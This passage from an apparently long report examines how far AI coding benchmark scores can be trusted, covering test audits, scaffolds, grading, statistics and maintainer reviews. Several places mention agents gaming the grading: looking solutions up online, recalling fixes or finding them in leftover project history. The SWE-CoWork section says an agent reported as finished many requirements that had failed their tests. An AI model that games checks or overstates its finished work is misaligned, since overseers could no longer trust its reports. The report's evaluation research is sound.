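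Memory is one possible source, as when the `edit_only` parameter appeared in GPT-5.2's output. A model can also guess, since `get_annotation` is a natural name for a function that gets an annotation, and a model with access to the surrounding code may follow the same conventions as the human developer. Aggarwal and Hu found four tasks that both AI judges flagged although human reviewers had found nothing wrong. In each, the tests require something the issue doesn't specify, such as an exact error message, yet nearly all the top agents pass.

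To tell guessing from recall, Aggarwal and Hu suggest asking models to supply the missing details from the issue, with and without the code, and comparing models released at different times. If a model could supply a detail only when it saw the code, that would suggest it had inferred the detail rather than remembered it.

Strict tests can lower a score of 97% by at most three points, since only 15 tasks are unsolved, but they could lower a score of 60% by more. Weak tests could be raising the 97% score by more than three points. Nobody knows by how much, because none of the three studies that rechecked passing patches included an agent scoring above 79%, and newer models may make fewer of the mistakes that weak tests miss.

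### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

Scale Labs says that its experts added context and clarified requirements for vague issues in SWE-bench Pro instead of discarding them. The descriptions include a list of requirements and, where necessary, the names of the functions that the tests will use. This should make the grading fairer, but it also changes the task. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* points out that solving an issue as a user wrote it is different from solving it from an edited specification. Pro's designers acknowledged that their tests could still reject valid alternatives.

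OpenAI audited SWE-bench Pro a few months after recommending it. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter checked the instructions, tests and model attempts for the 731 public tasks and flagged 286 as possibly broken. Two reviews of the flagged tasks followed. In one, AI agents explored each project's code, ran tests and looked at how models had failed, and a researcher then made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public set. In the other, five engineers reviewed each task, forming a first opinion before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.

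Both reviews found overly strict tests, unstated requirements, tests that covered too little, and task descriptions that pointed the model towards the wrong behavior. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of Pro.

The true share of broken tasks could be higher or lower. Nobody reviewed the 445 unflagged tasks in the same detail, so the audit may have missed faults there. On the other hand, the engineers saw only tasks that a filter had already flagged, so it isn't known how often they would have called an ordinary task broken. Aggarwal and Hu used two AI judges, which flagged 35% of the public tasks for overspecified tests alone, but they had no set of Pro tasks known to be sound on which to measure false alarms. They also report that another team collected 119 Pro tasks with publicly reported problems and revised 102 of them, 75 because the tests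 were too narrow.

At the time of the audit, the best model scored 80.3% on Pro's public set, passing about 587 tasks and failing the other 144. Even if all of those failures were on broken tasks, the model passed at least 56 of the 200 tasks marked broken in the agent review, or at least 105 of the 249 marked broken by the engineers.

Low-coverage tests explain some of these passes, because they make a task easier to pass. The agent review put about 30 tasks in this category, and the engineers put about 69. Even if the model passed all of them, it would still have passed at least 26 broken tasks of other kinds by the agent review's count, or 36 by the engineers' count. It may have passed those by guessing or remembering the detail the tests expected, or by finding the fix in project history left on the test machine. Some reviewers may also have called a task broken when its tests reject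 only some correct patches. A model could pass such a task fairly if it chose an approach that the tests accept.

Both reviews may undercount low-coverage tasks. OpenAI's filter relied partly on records of failed attempts, which reveal unfair failures better than undeserved passes. When SWE-ABS strengthened the tests for 150 Pro tasks, scores fell by an average of 16.5 points, slightly more than on Verified. Pro's tasks are much harder, but its tests don't seem any better at catching wrong patches.

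Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% on the repaired edition of Pro. A model could hardly score that high if many of the remaining tests rejected correct patches, which suggests that the repairs fixed most of the unfair failures.

### Tests written for the purpose

After the second audit, OpenAI recommended that experienced developers build new benchmarks specifically for testing models. The startup Datacurve had already released one, DeepSWE, in May 2026. It has 113 tasks from 91 open-source projects in five programming languages. Its developers wrote the tasks from scratch instead of taking them from past pull requests, and Epoch AI notes that the solutions were never added to the projects. Each task has a hand-written test program that checks what the software does, not how the code is organised. A patch for the Pylint task would pass such a test if the diagram showed the right type, regardless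 of the function's name.

VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that DeepSWE's reference solutions add 668 lines on average, compared with 120 for SWE-bench Pro, while its task descriptions are less than half as long. A shorter description leaves more decisions to the agent, so the tests must accept more kinds of correct solution. Writing such tests takes far more work than reusing a developer's, which may be why DeepSWE has so few tasks.

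Datacurve compared the grading in its benchmark, DeepSWE, with Pro's by drawing 30 tasks at random from each and running ten model configurations three times on each task. An AI judge decided whether each patch solved the problem. On Pro, the tests failed patches that the judge considered correct in 24% of cases and passed patches that it considered wrong in 8.5%. On DeepSWE, the figures were 1.1% and 0.3%. These are evidently shares of all attempts, rather than of the correct and wrong patches separately, because the two Pro figures add up to roughly the overall error rate of about a third that VentureBeat reports.

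One Pro task shows the same fault as pylint-4551. The human developer had reworked a private helper function. An agent's equally good solution put the same logic directly where the program needed it, but failed because the tests tried to import the helper.

Datacurve's comparison rests on an AI judge and 30 tasks from each benchmark, and the company has a commercial interest in it. The judge may also miss the same errors as the tests when it reads a patch of several hundred lines, which would make DeepSWE's grading look better than it is. OpenAI's later audit, which used human engineers, supports the finding that Pro often rejects correct patches, but there is no comparable outside audit of DeepSWE. *SWEPatchTest* (2026), a benchmark for AI-written tests, screened DeepSWE together with Pro and SWE-bench Multilingual and kept 619 of the 1,144 tasks. But it removed tasks that were too easy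 for its purpose as well as those with weak or overly specific tests, so the number removed isn't an error rate.

AI companies have adopted DeepSWE quickly. In October 2026, Berndt and colleagues found it in the reports for all three leading models they examined.

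## How agent software, answer parsing and chance move a score

Even with fair tests, the same model can get quite different scores on the same tasks, depending on the scaffold, the time allowed and the number of attempts. On MMMU, the score also depends on how a program extracts the model's answer. Scores also vary by chance, since an agent that attempts the same 500 tasks twice will rarely solve exactly the same ones both times.

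### Scaffold effects up to 2025

In 2025 Brand and Denain concluded that the scaffold affected results on SWE-bench Verified as much as the model did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 62.3% with one scaffold and 70.2% with a custom one. GPT-4o scored 23% with the SWE-Agent scaffold and 33.2% with Agentless. DeepSeek R1 scored 33% in Epoch AI's runs, while its developer reported 57.6% using Agentless. Some models often failed to call the tools in Epoch AI's scaffold correctly, which ended the attempt even if the model understood the bug.

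The public leaderboard shows even larger differences. Liu and colleagues found that entries from 2023 to 2025 pairing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with nine different scaffolds solved between 168 and 317 of the 500 tasks, a range of 29.8 percentage points. The scaffold's design can't explain the whole range, because teams also differed in skill and effort. Three entries with the same model and nominally the same scaffold solved 198, 277 and 314 tasks. Some scaffolds also did better than others with one model but worse with another, so adjusting scores by a fixed amount for each scaffold could not turn the leaderboard into a ranking of models.

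In a June 2026 position paper, Gorinova and colleagues argue that coding benchmarks were designed to test whether a model could write working code in one go, but evaluators now apply them to whole systems. Their main example is Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks on which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58.0% with Anthropic's scaffold, Claude Code, and 79.8% with another, ForgeCode. They want every leaderboard entry to specify the model, scaffold version, computing environment and dataset version, and to include at least one run in which something other than the model changes.

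One objection is that the whole system's score is what matters, because people use whole systems. Gorinova and colleagues agree that such scores are useful, but object to crediting them to the model alone. Terminal-Bench results may also exaggerate how much scaffolds matter in ordinary work, since developers could have tuned their scaffolds to the benchmark.

### Scaffold effects in 2026

Controlled comparisons show much smaller effects for the best recent models. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in three scaffolds (also called harnesses): mini-SWE-agent, which gives the model only a command line, and two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. On 391 Verified tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 95.1% with Claude Code, 93.4% with OpenCode and 93.1% with mini-SWE-agent.

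Liu and Han also reran every model with nothing changed, a check that most earlier comparisons left out. On the 45 Verified tasks rated as taking over an hour, a typical rerun changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as a typical change of scaffold. Changing the model changed the outcome of 26%.

Some scaffold effects were large, but only for particular combinations of scaffold and model. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model. OpenCode doesn't prompt the model to continue when a response reaches the length limit, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, however, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the 45 hard tasks.

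Dan and colleagues found a similar pattern when they ran three open models in three scaffolds on their repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. The best and worst scaffolds differed by 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling.

Results on private code are less certain. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 80 private tasks, using each company's own scaffold and a neutral one. The average differences between scaffolds were only about one point, but the 95% interval for Opus ran from 10 points worse with Anthropic's scaffold to 7.5 points better. Anthropic's scaffold scored 9 points lower than the neutral one on repository tasks and 24 points higher on contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way after seeing the data, so another experiment would have to confirm the pattern.

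Some models from late 2026 still depend heavily on their scaffolds. In the blog post *Smart models probably don't need their own harness*, micjm (2026) examined results from a coding benchmark run by the software company Ramp. Moving from its own scaffold to a generic one lowered GPT-6.1 Terra's score from 70.4% to 60.6%. The same change lowered Claude Fable 5.2's score only from 73.4% to 73.0% and raised Claude Opus 5.5's from 67.8% to 71.2%. Terra therefore beat Opus 5.5 when each used its own scaffold, but scored well below it when both used the generic one.

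micjm thinks stronger models depend less on their scaffolds. Strength can't be the whole explanation, because Muse Wonder lost only 0.8 points despite having about the same general benchmark score as Terra.

Scaffolds matter more when a model has a small context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, limited a model to about 20,000 tokens at a time. A scaffold that shortened old tool output and intervened when the agent got stuck raised the number of tasks solved from 43 to 72 out of 169.

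The choice of scaffold can affect cost and token use much more than the score. Liu and Han found that one scaffold could cost three to four times as much as another with the same model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, measured up to a 40-fold difference in tokens per solved task, while pass rates differed by at most 8 points.

### Effort, time limits and repeated attempts

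Many models have an effort setting that controls how much computation they spend on an answer. Dan and colleagues therefore report each score for a combination of model, effort setting and scaffold. On the repaired Pro tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4% at "xhigh" effort, and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 99.1% at "high". The difference is two tasks and could come from chance or from the different effort settings.

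Time limits also affect scores. Dan and colleagues allowed 50 minutes per task and graded whatever patch existed at the deadline. Gemini 3.8 Flash ran out of time on 78 tasks but passed 65 of them. If unfinished runs had counted as failures, it would have scored about 85% instead of 94.9%. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports that the computing set-up that runs the agent can by itself move scores by more than the few points that often separate the top leaderboard entries.

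Extra attempts can raise a score without any change in the model. If a model has probability q of solving a particular task on each independent attempt, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

An agent that has a 50% chance of solving a task on each attempt has a 94% chance of solving it at least once in four independent attempts. A scaffold that submits only one of the four patches won't do quite that well, because it has to pick a correct patch without access to the hidden tests. Brand and Denain prefer scores from a single attempt, which they consider closer to what someone using a coding tool experiences.

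Epoch AI's *Aider Polyglot* page describes a more generous rule for 225 programming exercises. A model that fails one sees the test results and gets a second try. On SWE-bench, this rule could reveal unstated requirements, since an error message might name a function the hidden tests require.

Readers often can't tell which rules and settings produced a score. In *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing*, Marie (2026) discussed the results published with several major models in one week of September, including GPT-6 and Fable 5.1. Marie complained that companies often publish very little information about the scaffold, prompts, tools or sampling method, which makes such results hard to compare.

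### How programs read answers to picture questions

MMMU doesn't need agent software, but its grading program has to find an answer in the model's response. In *Same Outputs, Different Scores*, Hasan and Lwowski (2026) stored five small open models' responses to several picture-based tests and graded the same responses under different rules.

In one question from MMAD, a test about defects in industrial products, a model had to say whether a part was defective. It replied only that the object was a nail. MMAD's own grader chooses the option whose spelling is closest to the response. Here that option was "Yes", so the grader marked the answer correct. A grader that rejects unclear answers would mark it wrong. Switching between these two rules changed the MMAD scores of two models by 21 and 22 points. The other three models always gave a clear letter, and their scores didn't change.

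Hasan and Lwowski found that MMMU's grader fell back on picking an option at random for between 4% and 27% of responses, depending on the model. These random picks added between 0.7 and 8.7 points to a model's score, compared with marking the responses wrong. Llama 3.2 gained the most, with random picks on 21% of questions. With four options per question, that should add only about 5 points, so part of its 8.7-point gain was probably luck.

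A model that reasons at length before answering may mention A, B and C before settling on D, so a program that searches the whole response needs a rule for which letter to count. Some scripts released with MMAD keep the first letter and others keep the last. For one reasoning model that always gave a readable answer, the first-letter rule produced a score of 68.9% and the last-letter rule 78.4%. The last letter matched the model's stated answer in every response that Hasan and Lwowski could compare. MMMU's original grader searches the whole response, while MMMU-Pro's searches only the text after the final "Answer:".

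Even punctuation can change a score. The grader for ScienceQA, the set of school science questions, accepts "The answer is B." but not "The answer is (B)." Accepting both forms raised Llama 3.2's score from 44.8% to 74.3%.

These results come from models small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. Leading models probably follow formatting instructions more reliably, so random picks are unlikely to explain MMMU-Pro scores near 90%. Changing only the rule for unreadable answers produced no reliable change in the ranking of the five models. Whether the parser takes the first or last letter is a more lasting concern, because it can affect even a model that follows the instructions perfectly.

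### Sampling error

A benchmark contains only some of the tasks that it could have contained, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different score. If the tasks are independent draws from one source, the standard error, which measures the typical size of this variation, is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

The standard error of a pass rate p on n tasks is √(p(1 − p)/n). At 80% on 500 tasks, that is √(0.8 × 0.2/500) = 0.018, or 1.8 points. If two models each score around 80% on separate samples of 500 tasks, the standard error of the difference between their scores is √2 × 1.8, or about 2.5 points. By the usual 95% standard, the difference has to be about twice that, or 5 points, before chance becomes an unlikely explanation.

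Smaller tests are much less precise. A score of 50% on 66 tasks has a standard error of about 6 points, and two models tested separately would have to differ by about 17 points for the gap to be statistically significant.

The formula leaves out systematic errors, such as those from flawed tests. It also understates the uncertainty about performance on software in general, because nearly half of Verified's tasks come from one project.

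Giving both models the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, since neither can benefit from an easier selection. Tasks that both solve or both fail don't show which model is better. If, out of n tasks, model A alone solves b and model B alone solves c, their scores differ by (b − c)/n, with a standard error of approximately √(b + c)/n. If they disagree on 50 of 500 tasks, the standard error is 1.4 points, so a difference of about 3 points is enough to tell the models apart, compared with 5 if each were tested on a separate sample.

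The score from a single run can still be misleading. Liu and Han cite an experiment in which ten runs of an unchanged set-up on Verified gave scores spread over 2.2 to 6.0 points. In their own first run with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on 445 tasks, the three scaffolds scored within 0.2 points of one another. In the second run, mini-SWE-agent scored 3.4 points below OpenCode, a statistically significant difference. They found no significant difference when they combined the two runs.

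### Whether the leaderboard can order its top entries

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues applied this kind of paired comparison to the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The top ten entries all solved the same 285 tasks and all failed the same 51. They differed on the other 164. The two leaders each solved 396 tasks, including 18 that the other failed.

The researchers compared each of the top thirty entries with the one below it and found that none of the 29 differences was statistically significant. For a typical pair of neighbouring entries, there were about 61 tasks that only one of the two solved. A significant difference would have required one entry to solve about 39 of these and the other 22, a gap of about 17 tasks, but the typical gap was one task. Entries further apart were easier to distinguish, and the researchers could sort the thirty into two or three groups, depending on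 how strictly they corrected for making many comparisons.

Removing the tasks that every leading system solves would spread the scores out, but it wouldn't help rank the systems, because those tasks don't affect a paired comparison. Adding more tasks of the same kind would help very slowly. Liu and colleagues estimate that separating a typical pair of adjacent systems near the top of the ranking would take about 26,000 tasks. Tasks on which the systems' results differ, with one system clearly winning more often, would be far more useful.

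The same test worked better on the original SWE-bench, which has 2,294 tasks. The 24 entries scored between 0.2% and 52.6%, and 14 of the 23 neighbouring pairs differed significantly.

The Verified entries in the analysis date from 2025 or earlier, and the best scored 79.2%, well below the latest models. Some of the latest scores are still too close to rule out chance. Claude Opus 5's 97.0% and Claude Mythos 5's 95.5% differ by 1.5 points, but if they are treated as separate samples, the difference would have to be about 2.4 points to be statistically significant. The two scores also come from different sources. Opus 5's lead of more than 14 points over GPT-5.5, with the same scaffold, is much too large to be due to chance. The lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two systems are equally good, since 500 tasks may be too few to reveal a small real difference.

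### An audit trail for each score

Ganhotra proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include the leakage checks, the second score for any cleaner subset, and a record of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated details the tests require and how much uncertainty remains. The proposal also covers companies' internal benchmarks. OpenAI, for example, reported 73.1% for GPT-5.5 on its own Expert-SWE test but disclosed nothing about its contents or how anyone had checked it.

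Companies could report some of this with little effort, since they already know which scaffold, effort setting and number of attempts they used. OpenAI reviewed Pro's tasks one by one but, according to Ganhotra, didn't publish its verdict on each. Liu and Han paid about 40 cents per attempt for Claude Opus 5.5 on Verified's hardest tasks, so a second run of all 500 tasks should cost around $200 at most. For picture-based tests, Hasan and Lwowski estimate that checking how a grader treats unclear answers takes about one person-day per benchmark. They recommend publishing the share of answers that the grader couldn't read, along with scores under at least two grading rules.

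Reviewing the coding tasks takes the most work. When Dan and colleagues repaired SWE-bench Pro, 23 engineers spent 404 hours on 200 tasks that earlier checks had flagged, or about two hours per task. A large AI company can spare that much time, but it could be a serious burden for a university group. Review also has to continue after publication, because some faults become visible only when a stronger agent writes a reasonable solution and the tests reject it. Running strong agents on Pro exposed 39 suspect tasks that a comparison of the instructions, tests and reference patches had missed.

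## Whether patches that pass the tests are useful

A patch that passes SWE-bench's tests has fixed the reported problem, at least as far as the tests check for it. A software team also wants to know whether a reviewer would accept the patch, whether the agent saved anyone time, and how much of a job the agent can take over. Researchers have measured each of these separately, with very different results.

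### What maintainers would merge

In March 2026 METR published a study in which four maintainers of SWE-bench projects (two from scikit-learn, one from Sphinx and one from pytest) reviewed 296 AI-written patches. The patches covered 95 tasks, about a fifth of SWE-bench Verified. They came from Epoch AI's runs of five models, ranging from the first Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from mid-2024, to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models' pass rates on these tasks were close to their pass rates on the full set, so the sample doesn't seem unusually easy or hard.

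METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the projects, and the maintainers reviewed them on GitHub, much as they would any pull request. They didn't know whether a person or a model had written a patch, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. The usual automatic checks weren't available, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed a set of tests. It also asked them to overlook missing tests, since nobody had asked the agents to write proper ones.

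Reviewers disagree about style and design, so they would reject some patches even if all of them were good. To measure this, METR included 47 of the original human patches, which the projects had merged years earlier. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them, though on average they rated the 47 patches 90% of the way to being ready to merge. METR divides each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model whose patches did as well as the human ones would score 100%.

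Suppose a model passes the tests on 60 of 100 tasks, and maintainers would merge 24 of those 60 patches. Its merge rate is 24%, 36 points below its automated score. Dividing 24% by 0.68 gives an adjusted merge rate of 35%, which reduces the gap to 25 points. The automated score needs no adjustment because all the human patches pass the tests.

The actual results were close to this example. The adjusted merge rate was on average 24.2 points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that maintainers would turn down roughly half of the patches that pass the tests, even after the adjustment. (Its averages imply slightly fewer, about four in ten.)

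The baseline is uncertain because it rests on only 47 patches. The usual 95% interval around 68% runs from about 55% to 81%, and METR's margin of error doesn't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 16 points with a baseline of 55% and about 30 with a baseline of 81%. Some maintainers may also have recognised human patches that were already part of their project, which would raise the baseline and make the models look worse. Overlooking missing tests had the opposite effect.

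METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 27 tasks and found only one where an acceptable patch had failed. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found many more tasks where acceptable patches could fail the tests, so the true merge rates may be somewhat higher than METR reports.

The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Only one person reviewed the pytest patches, so the larger gap there could reflect either the project's higher standards or that reviewer's.

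### Why maintainers rejected patches

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection. Some patches didn't properly fix the issue, and some broke other code. Low-coverage tests missed these errors, and better tests could catch many of them. Other patches worked but were badly written, for instance because the code was verbose or ignored the project's conventions.

The mix of reasons for turning down patches changed between models. Maintainers would have merged hardly more patches from Claude Opus 4 than from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but on many tasks where Claude 3.7 Sonnet had failed the tests, Opus 4 passed them and fell short only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Claude models. A rise in the SWE-bench score can therefore come largely from patches that pass the tests but that maintainers would still send back.

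METR also looked at whether the gap was growing. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automated score, but the standard error was 5.5 points, so the difference isn't significant at the 95% level. Among models that were the best available when released, the difference was 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn the gap seemed to narrow. METR treats the slower trend as weak evidence, and on these figures it could easily be due to chance.

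METR doesn't claim that the agents were incapable of writing mergeable patches. Each had one attempt and no feedback from a reviewer, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems. The study also used only one scaffold, and its newest model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out long before the models that pass nearly every Verified task. The gap between passing tests and being mergeable could be smaller for those models, particularly if code quality kept improving. It apparently hadn't closed by May 2026, since adding quality criteria to the refactoring tasks in SWE-Atlas still lowered every model's score.

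### Grading against maintainers' criteria

Having maintainers review every new model's patches would be slow and expensive. For FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, maintainers write down their requirements in advance. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects, written by more than 20 of the projects' maintainers. Each task took its author over 40 hours. The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro, but the agent also receives the project's guidelines on tests and style.

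Maintainers divide their criteria into blockers, which would stop them merging a patch, and non-blockers, such as readability. A patch passes if it satisfies every blocker and scores zero otherwise. A passing patch's score is the weighted share of all the criteria it meets. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, which covers a later version, reports this score averaged over five runs and notes that runs in which the agent looked up the solution online also get zero. Because no patch can score more than 100%, the average score can't exceed the share of patches that pass.

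Several of the checks are automatic. One runs the agent's own tests on the unrepaired code, where they should fail, because tests that pass there don't test the change. Another limits which files a patch may touch and how many lines it may add. An AI model assesses qualities that are harder to test, such as whether the code follows the project's conventions.

In one task from jsonschema, a C++ project, the agent has to create a function called `LOG_WARNING` that always prints warnings to the standard error stream, and use it for every warning in the codebase. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and sent the rest straight to the error stream. The user sees the same text either way. But if someone later changed `LOG_WARNING` to send warnings to a file, only the first line of each would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker,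 so the patch scores zero.

An ordinary test of the program's output couldn't detect this fault, which is the sort that makes software harder to maintain. But the task description doesn't explain how to handle warnings that run over several lines, and another maintainer might have merged the patch with a comment. Lu and colleagues want agents to work out what the maintainer intends, as a human contributor would. This is reasonable to test, but it makes some failures depend on one maintainer's idea of what is essential. METR's four maintainers rejected about a third of patches that their own projects had merged, so a second maintainer could well have chosen different blockers.

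When FrontierCode launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest score, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. It had scored 88.6% on SWE-bench Verified, but the difference doesn't measure code quality alone, because FrontierCode's tasks are also harder and described in less detail.

### What an AI judge adds to the uncertainty

FrontierCode uses AI to assess code quality, and a model can also rewrite the tests to fit the agent's patch, for example by substituting the function name that the agent chose. This prevents working patches from failing because the task didn't state the name the tests expect. But the model may also edit the application code, and a mistake at this stage could turn a deserved failure into a pass.

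To find weak criteria, each task's author tries to get a deliberately wrong solution accepted, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference one and checks that it passes. The author also writes four solutions of varying quality to see whether the scores separate them. In its own analysis, Cognition reports 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-bench Pro. Outsiders can't easily repeat that analysis because Cognition keeps the tasks secret to prevent leakage. Berndt and colleagues think that grading against such criteria is a good starting point, but that researchers still have to show that the scores measure code quality.

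A different benchmark gives some idea of how an AI judge errs. *CoworkerBench* (2026) tests agents on simulated days of office work, and an AI judge marks each day against a checklist that human reviewers have approved. Two reviewers graded 150 of the runs and agreed on a verdict for each. The judge reached the same verdict on 142 of them (94.7%) and passed the other eight, which the reviewers had failed.

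Models were much more lenient without the list of checks. When five models read whole runs without it and decided whether the agent had handled the day well, four of them objected to only 22% to 38% of the runs that the judge had failed, and they often described the mistake and approved of it. This supports FrontierCode's use of detailed criteria, though if its judge is also lenient, its scores will be slightly too high. The size of the error may be different for code, because office tasks differ from coding tasks.

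### Whether developers save time

A patch that a maintainer rejects may still be useful if fixing it takes less time than writing one from scratch. In an earlier comparison, METR (2025) estimated that patches that had passed the tests needed another 26 minutes of work on average before anyone could merge them, about a third of the 1.3 hours that the original developers had taken on average. The estimate is very rough. METR's own staff made it by comparing the patches with the human versions, and it covers one model on 18 tasks that required much larger changes than those in SWE-bench Verified. It also leaves out the time a developer spends instructing the agent and reading what it wrote.

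METR measured the total time tasks took in a randomised trial in early 2025. According to the blogger Willison, it recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who worked on their own projects. METR randomly assigned the tasks on which they could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The developers believed that AI had helped them, and on average misjudged its effect by about 40 percentage points. The best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified tasks on their own, so scoring at that level didn't guarantee that a model would save time for experts who already knew their code well.

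*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that METR began in August 2025. The trial included 57 developers, 10 of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that tasks took returning developers 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. For new developers, the estimate was 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

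METR regards these estimates as unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. Some participants also ran several agents at once or did other work while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long each task took.

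METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, but says its data are only very weak evidence of how much.

A fixed task avoids some of these problems because participants can't choose what to work on. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November pilot in which participants had eight hours to make a script for training a model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group working without AI, so it doesn't measure how much either model helps overall. The task also had a clear measure of success, which much software work lacks.

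### Handing over a whole assignment

When a company delegates a job to an agent, someone usually has to work out what the job requires. *SWE-CoWork* (Lei, Liu et al., 2026) puts agents in a simulated software organisation with 26 colleagues, each of whom knows only part of what the agent needs. Its 101 assignments each use a different real codebase and together cover 11 programming languages. The agent starts with a short handover note. It has to gather the requirements from colleagues and company records, resolve contradictions and make the changes. Hidden tests then grade those changes.

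The two best of the 11 models passed about 63% of the fail-to-pass tests, but each completed fewer than 8% of the assignments. *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 8 of the 101 assignments and Claude Opus 5.5 completed 7. No other model completed more than one.

These assignments are much larger than SWE-bench tasks. Their reference solutions add nearly 3,000 lines across 60 files on average. An assignment counts as complete only if every test passes, so one mistake is enough to fail it. If each assignment had ten independent requirements and an agent met each requirement 63% of the time, it would complete only about 1% of its assignments. The size of the assignments may therefore explain most of the gap between these results and scores of 97% on Verified.

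Missing information doesn't explain the low completion rate. When Lei and colleagues supplied all the requirements at the start, the test pass rates of GPT-6 Astra and another model, Seed Evolving, rose by about 16 points, but neither model completed more assignments. If failures had been scattered at random, completions should have risen noticeably too, so nearly every unfinished assignment must still have had at least one failed test.

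Claude Opus 5.5 sent 93% of its first questions to the right colleague but obtained only 64% of the requirements that colleagues held. According to Cornelißen, this was partly because it never asked again in 153 of the 450 cases where a colleague asked it to wait. It also failed to implement some requirements it had learned. Of the 826 requirements it reported as finished, 255 failed their tests, so a manager who relied on its reports would have greatly overestimated how much of the work was done.

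A language model also played the colleagues, and real ones might be more forthcoming or remind the agent about an unanswered question. Scores this low also don't prove that a person would do better. In CoworkerBench's human study, professionals working without AI fully passed only 6.2% of their simulated workdays. An unfamiliar company and a clock that ran eight times faster than real time made their work harder, but their result shows how severe all-or-nothing grading can be.

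CoworkerBench suggests that the hardest parts of a job for agents are those that involve other people. Agents passed 92.8% of the checks on technical work they could do alone, but 69.7% of those on how they worked with other people, such as whether they left a decision to the colleague responsible for it. The best agent, GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in at least one of three attempts on 84% of tasks, but in all three on only 50%.

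Agents have similarly low completion rates on other tests. In *Take It From Here* (2026), agents took over projects that were already under way. Across six combinations of model and scaffold, they fully delivered an average of about 5% of 37 targets. GPT-6 Astra did best, delivering four (10.8%). Payment integrations are smaller and better defined. *Top AI Coding Agents Pass the Tests but Finish Fewer Than 8%* (Faisal, 2026) reports an average score of 78.1% on a benchmark of these tasks from the payments company Stripe, but only 29.4% of runs passed every required check.

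Errors can also build up over a series of changes, but on SWE-bench a mistake in one patch never affects the next task. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gives agents 20 successive requests on the same code. On the last request, models passed the new tests in 84% to 94% of the series, but in 29% to 55% of those series the code failed at least one test from an earlier request or from the original project.

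### AI-written code at the companies that build the models

The strongest evidence that AI-written patches are useful is that the companies that know the models best rely on them. According to Anthropic's October securities filing, as reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (Infobae, 2026), Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Engineers increasingly direct the model and review its work instead of writing code line by line. Anthropic has a commercial interest in these figures, but a company would be unlikely to build its main product with a tool that produced mostly unusable code.

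This is compatible with METR's maintainer study. If a reviewer rejects half of an agent's first drafts, explains what is wrong, and merges the agent's corrected versions, the agent has still written all the merged code. The 90% figure shows that engineers at Anthropic can get acceptable code from Claude under supervision, while METR's figure is about drafts that nobody had commented on. Neither figure shows how often an agent could do the work with no one checking it.

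Anthropic is also not a typical software company. In February 2026, METR put the share of GitHub commits (saved sets of changes) written with Anthropic's Claude Code at about 4%. That figure covers only one company's tool and is many months old, but it suggests that Anthropic may have been far ahead of ordinary practice.

The amount of code is also a poor measure of what it achieves. Ronacher, a software developer, called GPT-6 Astra incredibly impressive in September but couldn't yet see how to use it for "actual software engineering". Ronacher compares the effect of AI to farming that gets more from each field but no more from each worker. This is one developer's experience, and Anthropic's engineers have evidently had a different one.

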